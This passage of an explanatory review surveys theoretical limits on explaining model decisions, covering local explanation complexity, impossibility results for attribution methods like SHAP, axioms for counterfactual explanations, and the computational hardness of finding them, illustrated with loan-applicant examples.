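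### Why local explanations can be simpler

An explanation of a whole model also explains its behaviour near any one case, so the best local explanation of a given complexity is at least as accurate there as the best global one. Rao tries to measure how much simpler a local explanation can be for smooth models, whose output changes by at most L per unit change in the inputs.

To describe a smooth model everywhere, an analyst can divide the range of each input into small steps and record one output for every combination. With ten steps per input, three inputs give 1,000 combinations and twenty give 10²⁰. For *d* inputs and a permitted error of δ, the description needs at most about

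(L/δ)^d × log(L/δ) bits

which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Many models need far less, since a linear formula takes only one weight per input and a constant. If the realistic cases all lie close to a simpler structure within the space of possible inputs, the exponent also falls. For example, it might be 10 instead of 1,000.

To describe the model near a single case, the analyst can record its output for that case. If every other case in the neighbourhood lies within δ/L of it, their outputs differ from the recorded one by at most δ. The number of bits needed then grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Rao claims that the local description stays this short for larger neighbourhoods too, but the proof omits the bits needed to store the different outputs there.

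The local explanation in this proof is also useless to most people. It amounts to telling a refused applicant that her score was 0.3 and that anyone almost identical to her would score about the same. This is short and accurate, but it doesn't mention her income, her debt or what she could change. The theorem shows that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones, but it doesn't settle whether useful local explanations are also simpler.

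### Attributions that do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its baseline output. It is linear, roughly, if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. The theorem also requires the possible models to be varied enough, a condition neural networks easily meet.

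Suppose an applicant uses the attribution to work out whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. In the worst case over the possible models,

chance of being right if it would raise the score + chance of being right if it would lower the score ≤ 1

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives her a one-half chance either way.

The proof uses the fact that models with opposite behaviour near a case can have identical attributions. Suppose two networks use only income, and both give the applicant a score of 0.3 and the baseline applicant 0.7. Completeness requires income's attribution to be −0.4 in both. But the score rises steadily with income in one network, while in the other it dips just above her income before rising. Any rule that uses the −0.4 to infer how the score behaves near her income gives the same answer for both networks, so it must be wrong about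 one. When the baseline is an average over many applicants, the networks' average outputs also have to match, but a flexible network can be adjusted elsewhere to achieve this.

This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about the networks that companies use. It also doesn't apply when the models are known to be simple. If the score were a straight-line function of income, an attribution of −0.4 would reveal its slope. Running the network again with a slightly higher income is an easy way to answer the applicant's question without an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of specifying the question first and then testing the model directly.

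### Five types of counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations describe changes to an input that would change the decision, but they can't have every desirable property. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines nine properties, or *axioms*, for methods that generate counterfactuals. It assumes that the inputs have a limited number of possible values and that every possible decision occurs for at least one case.

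| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | There is at least one explanation for every case |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision have the same explanations |
| Feasibility | The explanation cites only facts that are true of the case |
| Coreness | It cites only facts shared by every case with that decision |
| Sceptical validity | Changing all the cited facts and nothing else always changes the decision |
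| Novelty | It cites only facts that are not true of the case |
| Strong validity | The cited facts rule out the original decision, whatever else is true |
| Weak validity | Putting the cited facts into this case changes the decision |

They then prove that no method can satisfy all the axioms in any of seven sets. One set contains success, feasibility and weak validity. These three conflict because feasibility allows only facts already in the applicant's file, and putting those into her file changes nothing.

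Success, novelty and strong validity also can't all be satisfied together. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with a high income, high debt and a short credit history. She would get the loan if she paid off her debt. But low debt doesn't guarantee approval for everyone, because the lender refuses people with low debt and a low income, even if they have a long credit history. Novelty prevents the explanation from mentioning the high income she already has. So no explanation for her can cite only new facts and also guarantee approval whatever else is true.

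Amgoud and Cooper also prove which methods satisfy certain compatible sets of axioms, and these results yield five types of counterfactual. *Necessary* reasons are present facts whose absence would change the decision, while *sufficient* reasons are facts whose presence would change it. Elsewhere in the field, and in the loan example until now, a sufficient reason is a set of present facts that guarantees the existing decision. The table applies the five types to another refused applicant, who has a low income, low debt and a short history, and omits answers with superfluous facts.

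| Type | Defining axioms | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness and non-triviality | None |
| Local necessary | Feasibility and sceptical validity | Low income |
| Global sufficient | Strong validity | High income with low debt; high income with a long history |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty and strong validity | High income with a long history |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty and weak validity | High income |

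Refusals have no global necessary reason because refused applicants have no fact in common. High income is a global necessary reason for approval, since everyone the lender approves has it.

The sceptical answer is bad advice for this applicant. A high income would be enough for him, but the sceptical answer also requires a long history because it has to guarantee approval without relying on his low debt. The credulous answer is better for him, although it would mislead someone with high debt who read it as a general rule. Almost all existing methods produce credulous answers. Only the credulous and global sufficient types are certain to exist for every case.

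Amgoud and Cooper think people would prefer necessary reasons where they exist, because these can be more compact. In their example, a program recommends the beach if and only if the weather is hot. "If it had not been hot" covers both mild and freezing weather, while sufficient reasons have to list them separately. This advantage disappears when an input has only two values, such as high and low. They infer the preference from earlier findings that people like concise explanations, and they didn't test the five types on anyone.

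### Why finding an explanation can be hard

Amgoud and Cooper also analyse how hard these explanations are to compute. An analyst can check a credulous answer by running the model once on the altered file, but a sceptical sufficient answer, by definition, covers every possible applicant who has the cited facts. With 50 other yes-or-no inputs, that is more than 10¹⁵ applicants.

A method faster than checking every combination of inputs may exist for some models, but probably not for all. Suppose a network approves everyone with a high income, and also anyone with a low income whose other inputs satisfy some long logical formula. "Your income is low" guarantees a refusal only if no combination of the other inputs satisfies the formula. Finding out whether such a combination exists is the *satisfiability problem*, the standard example of an *NP-complete* problem. No one knows an algorithm that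 solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

The same problem arises with counterfactuals. If an applicant can't raise her income and asks whether any other change would get her the loan, the analyst has to find a combination that satisfies the formula. Checking a proposed change is easy, but finding one that works, or proving that none exists, may be hard.

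These results also concern the worst case. The lender's original rule takes only eight runs to check. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of branching questions, so an algorithm can quickly check whether some facts guarantee a decision by following only the branches compatible with those facts. A lender that must explain its decisions therefore has a reason to choose such a model, if the model performs well enough.

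### What remains possible

The complexity theorems rule out a short, complete account of any system that has learned a very large amount of detail with no simpler pattern behind it. They don't rule out a short account that is right in nearly every case, or one that is entirely true but covers only part of the system.

The impossibility results also don't rule out a common form for explanations of single decisions. Amgoud and Cooper's five types of counterfactual share one, since each consists of some facts and a claim about which cases would get a different decision. The types differ in whether the facts are present or new and in how many cases the claim covers. Their impossibility theorem shows only that no method of producing explanations in this form can satisfy all nine properties. The form covers the relation between inputs and decisions, so it can't describe a circuit inside the model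 or the reasons a language model states.

Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to give up on complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that are important for its use. They also want governments to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. But their definition of complete faithfulness combines accuracy with full coverage, and the theorem does not justify inaccuracy about what an explanation covers.

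The advice doesn't settle which parts are important or who should decide. Suzuki and Wang also leave it to future work to measure how faithful an incomplete explanation is. Rao suggests making the choice explicit by specifying, for each purpose, which cases the explanation must cover, how much error it may contain, what form it may take and how complex it may be. For an applicant who wants to reapply, a lender might require an explanation that covers all changes to her income, debt and credit history, contains no errors, lists counterfactuals and fits on half a page.
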